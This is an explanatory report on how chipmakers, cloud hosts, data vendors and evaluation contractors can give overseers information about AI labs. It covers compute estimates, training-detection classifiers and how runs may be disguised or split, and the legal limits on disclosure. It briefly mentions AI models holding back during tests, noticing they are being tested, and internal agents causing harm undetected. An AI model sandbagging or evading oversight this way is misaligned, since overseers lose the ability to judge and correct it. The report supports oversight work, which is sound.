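# Suppliers to AI labs as sources of oversight information

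## The suppliers and what an overseer wants to know

AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside suppliers provide much of what goes into these models: processors, data centres, training data and some of the testing. Most suppliers work for several competing labs at once, and each sees part of what its customers do. A supplier may therefore hold oversight information, meaning facts that help outsiders judge what a lab is building, how risky it is and whether the lab keeps its commitments.

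Chipmakers design the processors that AI models run on. Nvidia is the best known, AMD competes with it, and Huawei is the leading Chinese maker. Cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computing in their data centres; the research literature calls them "compute providers". Data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor hire people to write, label or grade the material that labs use to train and test their models. Evaluation contractors are outside organisations, paid or unpaid, that test a lab's models or review its safety claims. They include METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems; the safety research group Apollo Research; and, since September 2026, the consulting firm Accenture.

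One supplier can easily end up with rival customers. Many labs rent data centres because building them costs so much, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud*. A host that has paid for expensive buildings has good reason to rent to all of them. On 10 April 2026 CoreWeave (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to run Anthropic's models and said that nine of the ten leading model providers now used its platform. The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* lists Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the others. Meta had committed a further $21 billion to CoreWeave the day before the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports that the capacity for Anthropic will include several types of Nvidia chip. So CoreWeave, using Nvidia's chips, deals directly with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI,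 which would never show one another their order books.

Evaluation contractors are in a similar position. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and to do so it needs to restrict what its own staff can see. When a lab gives it access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's outputs (METR, 2026).

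Some suppliers are also AI labs. Google develops models, designs chips and rents out computing power, and its cloud customers include Anthropic, a competitor. In 2024 Heim and colleagues observed that the most advanced AI research was taking place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. When a supplier that is also a lab provides information about a lab, it may be reporting on itself or on a rival.

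### The overseer's questions

An overseer may be a regulator, legislator, journalist, investor or researcher. These overseers have different reasons, but they mostly want to know the same few things about a lab.

One thing an overseer wants to know is how much computing a lab uses. The common measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Lawmakers like this measure because it is a number and roughly indicates how capable a model might be. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials who enforce export controls also worry about diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips to a buyer or country barred from having them.

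Overseers would also like to know what abilities a lab is training for, preferably before the model exists. If a lab ordered several thousand expert-written exercises in breaking into computer networks, the order would suggest that it wants next year's model to have that skill, which tests of this year's model could not show.

An overseer would also want to know about the behaviour of models that the public cannot use. Labs run some models internally for months before release, and may never release others. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading labs, gives this as one reason tests of public products will show less and less of the risk. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* considers whether a lab's internal agents, models that carry out tasks on its computer systems with little supervision, could do serious harm without anyone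 catching them. It also considers how much AI is speeding up the lab's own progress.

METR also wants to examine incidents inside labs where a model did something its developer did not intend, and to ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems. The question has become more pressing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a run of such incidents in 2026.

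Finally, overseers ask whether a lab's safeguards match its promises. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria because it was unclear what they committed each company to do, even as new laws were starting to treat them as a way to hold the companies accountable. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether a company follows its framework than to score the document.

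Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone is ready to "verify" or "audit" much of this. Labs do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could show to be true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. This serious objection applies most to judgements such as "our safeguards are adequate", which even a supplier with perfect access would struggle to settle. It applies much less to a count of chips or the date of an incident, and suppliers are likely to be most useful on plain factual questions like these.

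### Why the answers have to come from someone else

The lab's own publications are the most obvious place to look for answers, but labs publish selectively, and some explain why. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The withheld information would answer a good part of the first two questions above.

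Such reasons can be sound. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and few people would want those details published. But a reader cannot tell a prudent omission from a convenient one. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that oversight of the leading labs often relied on the labs' own reports, and that the incentive to obscure the results was growing.

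Employees know more than any publication contains, but their contracts, usually non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), forbid them from sharing it. An employee who breaks an NDA risks being fired and sued, so an overseer cannot count on a steady flow of information from staff.

A lab can also invite outsiders in, on terms it sets. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, labs usually grant access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. Many of these contracts let the lab redact information from an outsider's report before publication. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR study how far AI was accelerating its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence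 METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered. That is much better than publishing nothing, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access as well. The pilot programme that followed in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

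Chipmakers, cloud hosts and data vendors are attractive sources mainly because they learn facts about a lab by doing business with it, and the lab did not select those facts for an audience. But they also sign contracts and have their own interests to protect.

### Monitors, auditors and regulators

A supplier that learns about a lab through ordinary business is an informal monitor, which is very different from one whose job is to find things out. CoreWeave must know roughly how much computing Anthropic rents, because it bills Anthropic for it. But that doesn't give CoreWeave a duty to look into what Anthropic does with the computing, a right to see more than the work requires, or an obligation to tell the public anything.

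An auditor has a mandate. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes an audit as a process in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records and claims, so that others can rely on the information or be confident that the organisation meets a standard. For AI labs, the paper proposes that auditors also get deep and secure access to non-public information. It also notes that audits need a meaningful standard, and Cotra's objection applies again here. A regulator has more power than an auditor, because the law lets it demand records that a lab would rather withhold and punish a lab that breaks the rules.

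In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given it access to the model and its raw reasoning, shared internal incidents, and answered questions about the model's risks. But METR (2026) worked under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The two organisations informally understood that the review would check only for confidential material, and METR reported that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR wrote that nobody should read the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

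Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI abused its position, and METR supported the arrangement as a way to try methods without the friction of a formal relationship. But if OpenAI had blocked an alarming conclusion, the public might never have learned of it.

Since then some labs have brought in embedded evaluators, who are an evaluation contractor's staff working inside a lab with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to employees. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as OpenAI's first group.

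This is closer to auditing than the June evaluation was, but it still falls some way short. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. The legal basis is also thin, since Anthropic acted on its own commitment and on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by companies in September 2026 to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

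A government can also give an informal monitor a legal duty without turning it into an auditor. The usual method is a know-your-customer rule, which requires a supplier to identify its customers and keep or report records about them. Banks already work under such rules, and airlines have to check who their passengers are. Executive Order 14110 began to extend this approach to cloud hosts, calling on them to identify foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to include domestic customers at the frontier. They also wanted hosts to verify some of what labs reported and, in some cases, cut off labs that broke the rules. A host under a reporting rule would still know only what it learns from doing business with its customers, but it could no longer choose to withhold what the rule required it to report.

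### Three tests for what a supplier says

A disclosure is any statement by a supplier, public or confidential, that conveys oversight information. It might be a sentence in a press release, a filing with a regulator or a remark to a journalist. How useful it is depends on the answers to three questions.

An overseer needs to know whether a supplier can observe what it reports. A cloud host can measure how much computing a lab rents, so its report of that amount is evidence. But it normally cannot tell what data the lab is training on, so anything it says about the data is closer to a guess, even if it is honest.

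An overseer needs to know whether a supplier is allowed to disclose the problems it finds, because NDAs and redaction rights determine much of what reaches the public. If a contract forbids an evaluation contractor from mentioning a problem, the contractor's silence is no reassurance that the problem doesn't exist.

A statement is a self-serving disclosure if the supplier would have reason to make it whether or not it was true. CoreWeave's "nine of the leading ten" is an example, since a company that sells computing would like investors and customers to believe it regardless. The figure may well be right, and a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading its shareholders, but the statement alone should not persuade anyone who doubted it. A chipmaker's assurance that none of its products reach banned buyers could be even less reliable, if the company loses track of its chips after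 the first sale and would also issue the denial anyway. A statement against interest is more credible because making it harms the speaker, for example by losing it a customer or a contract.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this last test. It is how much more probable a statement is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(statement | claim is true) / P(statement | claim is false)

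Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud host boasts of a very large order from a lab. It would do so with probability 0.9 if the order were that large and 0.3 if it were much smaller, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Now suppose an evaluation contractor that depends on a lab's goodwill reports a serious safety failure there. It would do so with probability 0.2 if the failure had happened and 0.01 if it had not, so the ratio is 20. The contractor's report is far stronger evidence than the host's boast, even though the contractor would usually say nothing about a real failure.

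## Work out what each supplier can see

A supplier learns about a lab through what it sells to the lab, and usually knows little else about it. Some other facts it could find out, but only with extra effort. These facts cause the most trouble, because a supplier that says it has no evidence of a problem may never have looked for any.

### Chipmakers

A chipmaker knows what it has sold, to whom, and where it delivered the goods. Customers order large quantities well ahead of delivery, so the order book shows early how much computing power they expect to have. When a big cluster keeps failing, the customer's engineers may have to tell the chipmaker how many chips they have linked together, and how, to get help.

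Often, though, the supplier's customer is not the lab. Nvidia's sales records may show a delivery to CoreWeave without showing which of the labs that rent from CoreWeave will use the chips. Some chips are also sold through resellers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, where its customers have passed screening and background checks. Nvidia may know only what the reseller passes on about those customers. Labs also get chips from more than one source. Google designs its own, so Nvidia's orders cover only part of the computing available to Google and to anyone who rents from it.

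Nvidia can now also receive data from its chips after delivery, through software called Fleet Intelligence that data centre operators install on their own machines. Nvidia first announced it as "opt-in" software for keeping large numbers of chips in working order. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning newer companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips, in order to combat smuggling and diversion. Customers can use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, audits them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, which would give them a commercial reason to comply.

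A small program on each machine sends Nvidia a stream of readings, including power use, temperature, errors and how busy the chips are. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the program collects data only about the machine and cannot change its settings. Its source code is public, so customers can check what data it sends. The software also checks every day that nobody has tampered with a chip. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration, signs the result with a digital certificate stored on the chip, and sends it to an Nvidia service, which compares it with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. This check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the widely used H100.

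The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a message is sent, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is much less informative, because a congested network can delay messages from a nearby chip. An Nvidia official compared the accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. That may be enough to raise doubts about which country a chip is in, but an overseer should not expect it to identify a building.

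Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as a single large training run might use. A smuggler has no reason to enrol stolen or diverted chips, so a clean record for the enrolled ones is weak evidence about the rest. A gap between the number of chips a company bought and the number reporting could be more useful. If a company bought 10,000 chips and only 8,000 report, Nvidia has a reason to ask about the other 2,000. Nvidia also says it will continue to check products at customers' sites.

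The November requirement applies to foreign neoclouds, so it changes little for an overseer interested in the leading US labs. Nvidia also doesn't learn from it what a renter is doing with the chips. Nvidia might be able to infer some of that with extra effort, because researchers have used similar readings to recognise training, but the company presents the data as a way to find faults and idle machines.

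### Cloud hosts

A host runs the machines, so it can follow a lab's use of them day by day. Heim and colleagues studied privacy policies and interviewed six commercial hosts in 2023 and 2024 to learn what they already record. Hosts keep names, billing addresses and payment details, and log which machines each customer had and for how long. They monitor power use and the traffic between machines to keep the data centre running, and some also record how hard each chip is working. A customer could give a false name but would struggle to falsify its chip-hours, because the host counts them.

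Hosts also know the network layout. A large training run normally needs chips that can exchange data quickly, so a customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips on one fast network is more likely to be planning such a run than a customer who asks for the same number in scattered groups.

Hosts normally do not inspect a customer's code, data or training settings without permission unless maintenance or the law requires it. So a host usually cannot say, for example, whether a lab ran a promised safety test. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing", which runs code in a protected part of a chip that even the host cannot read, might eventually let a lab prove such a fact without revealing anything else. In 2024 they judged that the approach still needed development.

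If a lab owns its data centres, no outside host has these records. Heim and colleagues wanted oversight to cover this case too, so that a company could not avoid a rule by using its own data centres.

### From chip-hours to training compute

An overseer can turn a host's billing records into an estimate of training compute:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

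Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. It is well below 100% in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a lab uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly that of an H100. They run for 90 days, or 7.776 × 10^6 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

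With 30% utilisation the answer is 2.3 × 10^26, and with 50% it is 3.9 × 10^26.

The host knows from its bills how many chips it supplied and for how long. The maker's data sheet lists peak speed, but this depends on the number format the chip uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak of Nvidia's older A100 as 312 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 624 trillion in an 8-bit one, so a host that guesses the wrong format could be out by a factor of two. Utilisation is also uncertain. Hosts that record chip activity can estimate it from measurements, and the rest have to assume a value.

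Anyone who receives a finished FLOP figure should therefore ask for the inputs. Heim and colleagues, for instance, estimate that reaching 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26 operations for those inputs, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26.

The result is also an upper limit on the size of any one training run, because the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs. Billing records are therefore better for ruling out a claim about a run than for proving one. Even at 100% utilisation, which is unachievable, the chips in the example could perform only 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If someone alleged that the lab had used them to train a 10^27-operation model in that time, the host could disprove this from its bills alone.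 But it could not prove that a 3 × 10^26 run had taken place, since the lab might have spent the same chip-hours on ten smaller models or on answering customers' questions.

#### When several hosts each see a part

Suppose the lab rents the same 100,000 chips from four hosts, 25,000 from each, and uses them together. At 40% utilisation, each host would calculate about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A rule requiring reports above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the revoked US executive order, would not oblige any of them to report, although the whole run would use about three times that much compute. Even at 50% utilisation, each host's share would be 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

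A lab may use several hosts for innocent reasons. Anthropic rents from both CoreWeave and Google, and a lab that wants a great deal of computing may have to rent from whichever suppliers have capacity. But a lab could also split a run to hide it, which researchers call "compute structuring", after the breaking up of bank transactions to avoid reports. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that newer training methods make this much more feasible because they need less communication between sites, but it treats the likelihood of anyone trying it as uncertain. A host might notice heavy traffic to outside machines, but it would struggle to interpret it without information from the other hosts.

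Heim and colleagues recommend that hosts record the rate of computing as well as the total. The rate helps when a lab moves a run from one host to the next. If the lab had used all 100,000 chips at each of the four hosts in turn, for 22.5 days each, every host would still have seen a total of 7.8 × 10^25 operations, but it would also have seen 4 × 10^19 operations per second, enough to pass 10^26 within a month. When the lab uses all four hosts at once, each sees only a quarter of that rate, so neither the rate nor the total reveals the run.

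Somebody has to combine the suppliers' records, and they will need chip-hours by type of chip, with dates and the customer's verified identity, because adding four FLOP totals calculated with different utilisation figures would not give a reliable result. They will also have to avoid double counting where one host rents machines from another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that 100,000 H100s could be spread across 20 data centres with 5,000 each, so smaller clusters would need monitoring as well. In the worked example, each of those 20 sites would account for only about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

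### Telling training from other use

Applying a threshold on training compute also requires distinguishing training from inference (running an existing model to answer requests). In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought hosts could probably do this for large jobs without reading any code. They expected frontier training to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among them and little traffic to the outside. Classifiers, programs that sort jobs into categories, had reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads in one research dataset.

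The paper gives two reasons for caution about that figure. Researchers had mostly generated the data by running the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate might be far too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator.

Several experiments in 2026 have improved on this. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) comes closest to a host's position. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, its classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and updating the classifier to catch it. When they designed disguises with full knowledge of an earlier classifier, the improved version caught between 43% and 87% of training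 that used a disguise it had not been trained on. It caught at least 99.6% of disguises spread over several chips.

This favours hosts over outside inspectors. A lab that rents machines controls its own software but not the host's system underneath, which can collect the readings. A lab that owns its machines can feed a monitor false readings unless the hardware prevents it. Rahman and Tajdari say their result depends on such protection. The largest machines they tested had eight chips, so their experiment is weaker evidence about a cluster of 100,000 chips.

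False alarms are still a problem at this level of accuracy. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training jobs as training. Suppose a host checks 1,000 jobs and 20 of them are training. The classifier would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 of the other 980, so most of its alarms would be false. Hosts can reduce false alarms by checking only customers with enough chips for a frontier run. Heim and colleagues also suggest asking those customers to declare what they are doing and following up where the classifier is unsure.

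#### Measurements from outside the machine

For labs that run their own data centres, researchers have tried sensors that the operator does not control. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of job. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of data. Most attempts to disguise the work failed, though one cut detection to between 48% and 88% until they added a rule aimed at it. To use this method, an overseer would need physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site.

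A meter on the building's power supply would be much less intrusive. Thousands of chips training together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this cycle. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found escaped detection in 13% of runs over a day, and in small-scale tests it took 93% to 267% more computing to train the model equally well. These numbers are promising, but none come from a real data centre, and some other kinds of work also produce a regular cycle.

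Power is a much poorer guide to how much computing took place. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so many low-energy operations can use as much electricity as a few high-energy ones. Kimpson and colleagues studied how much extra work an operator could hide behind a power reading that appears to match the declared work. On A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done at its declared settings. They could reduce this to 0.059 only by giving the inspector additional powers, such as rerunning the declared work. An overseer who wants to measure computing should ask the host for chip-hours and be suspicious of estimates based on electricity alone.

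#### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning makes classification harder. The model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts is the same sort of work as inference. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens (fragments of words), generating text took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. With longer answers it took more than 95%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports that generation takes most of the time.

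A host that looked at such a run for a few seconds would usually see it generating text and might well mistake it for inference. The probe experiment does not show whether a classifier would do better, because Gargiulo and Kulp tested only fine-tuning and made sure every training recording contained a complete model update. In reinforcement learning, updates can be much further apart. Longer observation should help, but a host's report that a customer only runs inference is weaker evidence than a report that the customer is training something large.

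Reinforcement learning can also affect the compute estimate, because chips that finish their share of the generation early may sit idle. In one step that *History Rhymes* examined, the first chip to finish was then idle for about 76% of the generation phase. A host that assumed 40% utilisation for a run with many such gaps could overstate the training compute considerably.

### Data vendors

Data vendors can learn what a lab wants its models to do, though they know little about chips. The lab has to describe the expert work it orders, and the description is often more specific than anything it would publish.

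Suppose a lab orders 3,000 exercises in which a biologist must work out why an experiment failed. The vendor can see from the task instructions what kind of problem the lab cares about, and from the grading rubric, a list of what earns or loses marks, what the lab considers a good answer. The lab also has to specify whom to recruit, and a request for people with ten years in a laboratory suggests that it is aiming higher than a request for biology students would. If the lab ordered only 200 chemistry exercises over the same period, the vendor also has a rough idea of the lab's priorities.

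The order may still not show whether the lab wants to train the skill, test whether an existing model has it, or teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The rubric is often the best evidence of which it is. If a correct diagnosis earns full marks, the lab wants that ability, at least in the model it is testing. If declining to help earns full marks, the order is probably part of a safeguard. A leaked list of subjects and volumes without the rubrics could therefore be badly misleading, since a lab that spends heavily on biological safety might appear to be building an expert in biological weapons.

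An order also doesn't show that the plan worked. The lab may reject the exercises, leave them out of the final training run, or use them and see no improvement. After delivery, the vendor normally doesn't learn whether any of this happened.

Vendors sometimes see a model's answers before the public does, because labs pay people to compare two answers or mark one against a rubric. A few impressive answers are weak evidence about how the finished product will perform, since the graders may not know which model they are looking at and the lab chose the questions. They are better evidence that the lab already has a model that can do the task.

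What a source can see also depends on their job at the vendor. A freelance grader sees the tasks on one project and may not know the customer's name. The vendor's managers see the volumes and invoices, and with extra effort they could compare customers. If three rival labs asked for the same rare expertise within a few weeks, the managers might notice an industry trend that none of the labs could see from its own orders. Having so much information in one place makes vendors attractive to thieves as well as overseers, as the data breach at Mercor illustrated.

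Vendors also have partial records, because each sees only its own share of a lab's orders. Pooling these records is harder than pooling records of computing use, because exercises have no common unit like the chip-hour. Labs can produce a lot of training material without any vendor, by having models write it or by using tasks that a computer can mark. So although an order is evidence of interest in a subject, an overseer can infer very little from the absence of one.

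### Evaluation contractors

What an evaluation contractor can see depends on what the lab has agreed to show it. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the scores it gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its design, its training data and the documents from its development.

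The access–risk matrix by Hurel and colleagues divides access more finely, into six types that range from sending queries to working with training data, evaluation data and the lab's computing infrastructure. For each type, it rates the severity of seven security risks, including theft of the model and accidental exposure. The ratings help explain why an evaluator may get less access than it asks for, since access to a model's weights would help a thief as well as an evaluator. The researchers drew on 39 experts, including some from the labs, and Google supported the project. Overseers can use the matrix to ask what kind of access an evaluator had, but it does not settle how much access a lab should give.

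Black-box testing can show that a model can do something dangerous, because one success is enough. It is much worse at showing that a model cannot do something, because the evaluator may have prompted it badly or the model may have held back. Raw reasoning text, which many models write before they answer, can help. For example, it might include a suspicion that the model is being tested, which an evaluator who saw only the final answer would miss.

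An overseer needs more than access to the model. An evaluator with a complete copy of the weights might still not know whether the lab had a serious incident last month, or whether managers skipped a step in their own safety procedure. Finding out takes incident reports, internal documents and conversations with staff. METR received some of this for its review of GPT-5.6 Sol. Embedded evaluators can get more, because they can ask about things that nobody wrote down. They may still not see everything, so an evaluator should report who chose the documents and whether anyone refused a request.

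Evaluators who test a model before release typically receive a checkpoint, a version saved partway through development. The lab may then train it further or add new safeguards. An evaluator's accurate description of the checkpoint can therefore be wrong about the version released to the public, or about a later one that the lab uses only internally.

### Which supplier can answer which question

The table shows what each kind of supplier can see that bears on the questions overseers ask most often. It assumes ordinary business records for the first three kinds of supplier. What evaluation contractors can see depends on the access the lab has granted them.

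| Overseer's question | Chipmakers | Cloud hosts | Data vendors | Evaluation contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing does the lab use? | Chips sold, often to a host rather than the lab | Best source, but only for the host's own share | Almost nothing | Only if the lab shares its figures |
| Have export-controlled chips reached barred buyers? | First buyer, and rough location of some enrolled chips | Who rents the host's own chips | Nothing | Normally nothing |
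| What abilities is the lab training for? | Nothing direct | Probably whether large-scale training is under way, but not its aim | Best early source, though the purpose of an order may be unclear | Abilities of the versions tested, and plans if the lab shares them |
| How do unreleased models behave? | Nothing | How busy the chips are, but not what the model does | Some answers, often without the model's name | Best source, within the access granted |
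| Has a model caused an incident inside the lab? | Nothing | Only signs that affect the host's own systems | Normally nothing | What the lab reports or embedded staff notice |
| Do safeguards match the lab's promises? | Nothing | Security of the host's buildings and network | Fragments, such as rubrics that reward refusals | Best source, but often a matter of judgement |

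## Check what a supplier is free to say

A cloud host may know how many chip-hours a lab used in October but not be free to share the figure. Contracts restrict what suppliers can disclose, and several areas of law restrict them even without a contract. These limits depend on who is asking, since a host that would break its contract by answering a journalist may be legally required to answer a court. An overseer should therefore work out whom a supplier could lawfully tell before drawing conclusions from its silence.

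### What contracts forbid

An NDA typically defines confidential information broadly and lets the recipient use it only for a stated purpose. It usually exempts information that is already public or that the recipient knew beforehand or worked out independently. If the recipient breaks the agreement, the other side can sue for damages or ask a court to stop further disclosure.

An NDA binds only the parties to it, so suppliers pass the obligation down. A lab signs an NDA with a data vendor, and the vendor signs one with each of its freelancers. A freelancer who tells a reporter about a biology project is normally breaking the agreement with the vendor. The freelancer may never have seen the vendor's contract with the lab, and the reporter is not a party to either agreement.

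Many commercial contracts also stop either side from naming the other in public without permission. Anthropic, for example, very likely approved the wording of CoreWeave's press release about their agreement, so the release is partly Anthropic's own statement.

Cloud hosts make further promises about customers' data. In its standard customer agreement, Amazon Web Services promises not to disclose a customer's content to any government or third party unless it must to comply with the law or a "binding order of a governmental body". Content means whatever the customer puts on the machines, which for a lab would include code, training data and model weights. Names and billing details fall into a separate category, "Account Information", so the promise doesn't settle whether Amazon may reveal how many chips a lab has rented.

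Amazon may still not be free to publish the number. A lab that spends billions of dollars on computing negotiates its own contract, which very probably makes volumes and prices confidential. These contracts are rarely public, but an overseer can ask a host whether its agreements allow it to report to a regulator. The host may be able to answer without discussing any customer.

### Trade secrets, securities and competition

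Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab's chip orders, grading rubrics and test results for unreleased models could all qualify. The owner can seek damages and a court order against further disclosure. The owner can also sue someone who never signed an NDA, if that person knew the information came from a breach of confidence.

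The Act gives immunity to individuals, including suppliers' workers, who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements if they want to claim extra damages later, and the Act counts individual contractors and consultants as employees for this purpose. A freelance grader who suspects that a project is illegal can therefore take the rubric to a prosecutor. The immunity does not cover showing it to a newspaper or reporting something dangerous but lawful.

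Many suppliers or their customers are publicly traded, so securities law restricts how suppliers share material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If an engineer at a cloud host learns that a lab has doubled its order and tips off a friend, who buys the host's shares before the announcement, both may be guilty of insider trading. The company must also follow Regulation FD, a US rule against giving material information selectively to analysts and investors. If it tells an analyst about the order, it must also tell the public. The rule does not prevent a confidential report to a regulator, but it makes a listed supplier's staff careful about background conversations.

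Competition law is a particular problem for a supplier shared by rivals. Suppose a data vendor tells each of three labs what the others pay biologists, on the understanding that none will pay more. Even if the labs never speak to one another, a US court could find that they formed a cartel through the vendor. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and the vendor, as the hub, can be liable too. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that competition authorities could fine a consultancy for helping manufacturers run a cartel, even though it did not trade in their market.

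A supplier that sends each lab's figures to a regulator in confidence runs little risk of this kind. Publishing them is riskier, because rivals can use one another's current prices and plans to coordinate. US agencies used to advise that a survey was generally safe if an outside party collected the data, the figures were at least three months old, and at least five firms contributed, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any statistic. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, and it would have been hard to satisfy anyway with so few leading labs. If a host publishes the combined computing use of two labs, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's.

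### When a supplier may or must speak

A court order or a valid subpoena can override an NDA, so a legislator or regulator with subpoena power can get much more from a supplier than a researcher can. Most NDAs allow such disclosure but require the supplier to tell the lab first, where the law permits, so that the lab can challenge the demand.

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computing services to the public, such as cloud hosts, from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. Exceptions include the customer's consent and emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. The Act does not stop hosts from giving private recipients records that reveal no content. Under this statute alone, a host could give a lab's chip-hours to a journalist more easily than to a federal agency, although its contract would probably forbid both. Lawyers could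 argue about whether a large private lease is a service "to the public". A voluntary reporting channel to the government should have the labs' consent in their hosting contracts, or another legal basis.

Listed suppliers also have to make some facts public. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Companies must also publicly file some important contracts, often with prices and quantities blacked out. These filings are useful because companies must make them by law and face penalties if the filings mislead investors.

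#### Export controls and "knowledge"

US export-control rules make it risky for a supplier to ignore warning signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains how in its "Know Your Customer" guidance (15 CFR part 732, supplement 3). Senator Elizabeth Warren relied on this guidance in a letter to Nvidia dated 1 June 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

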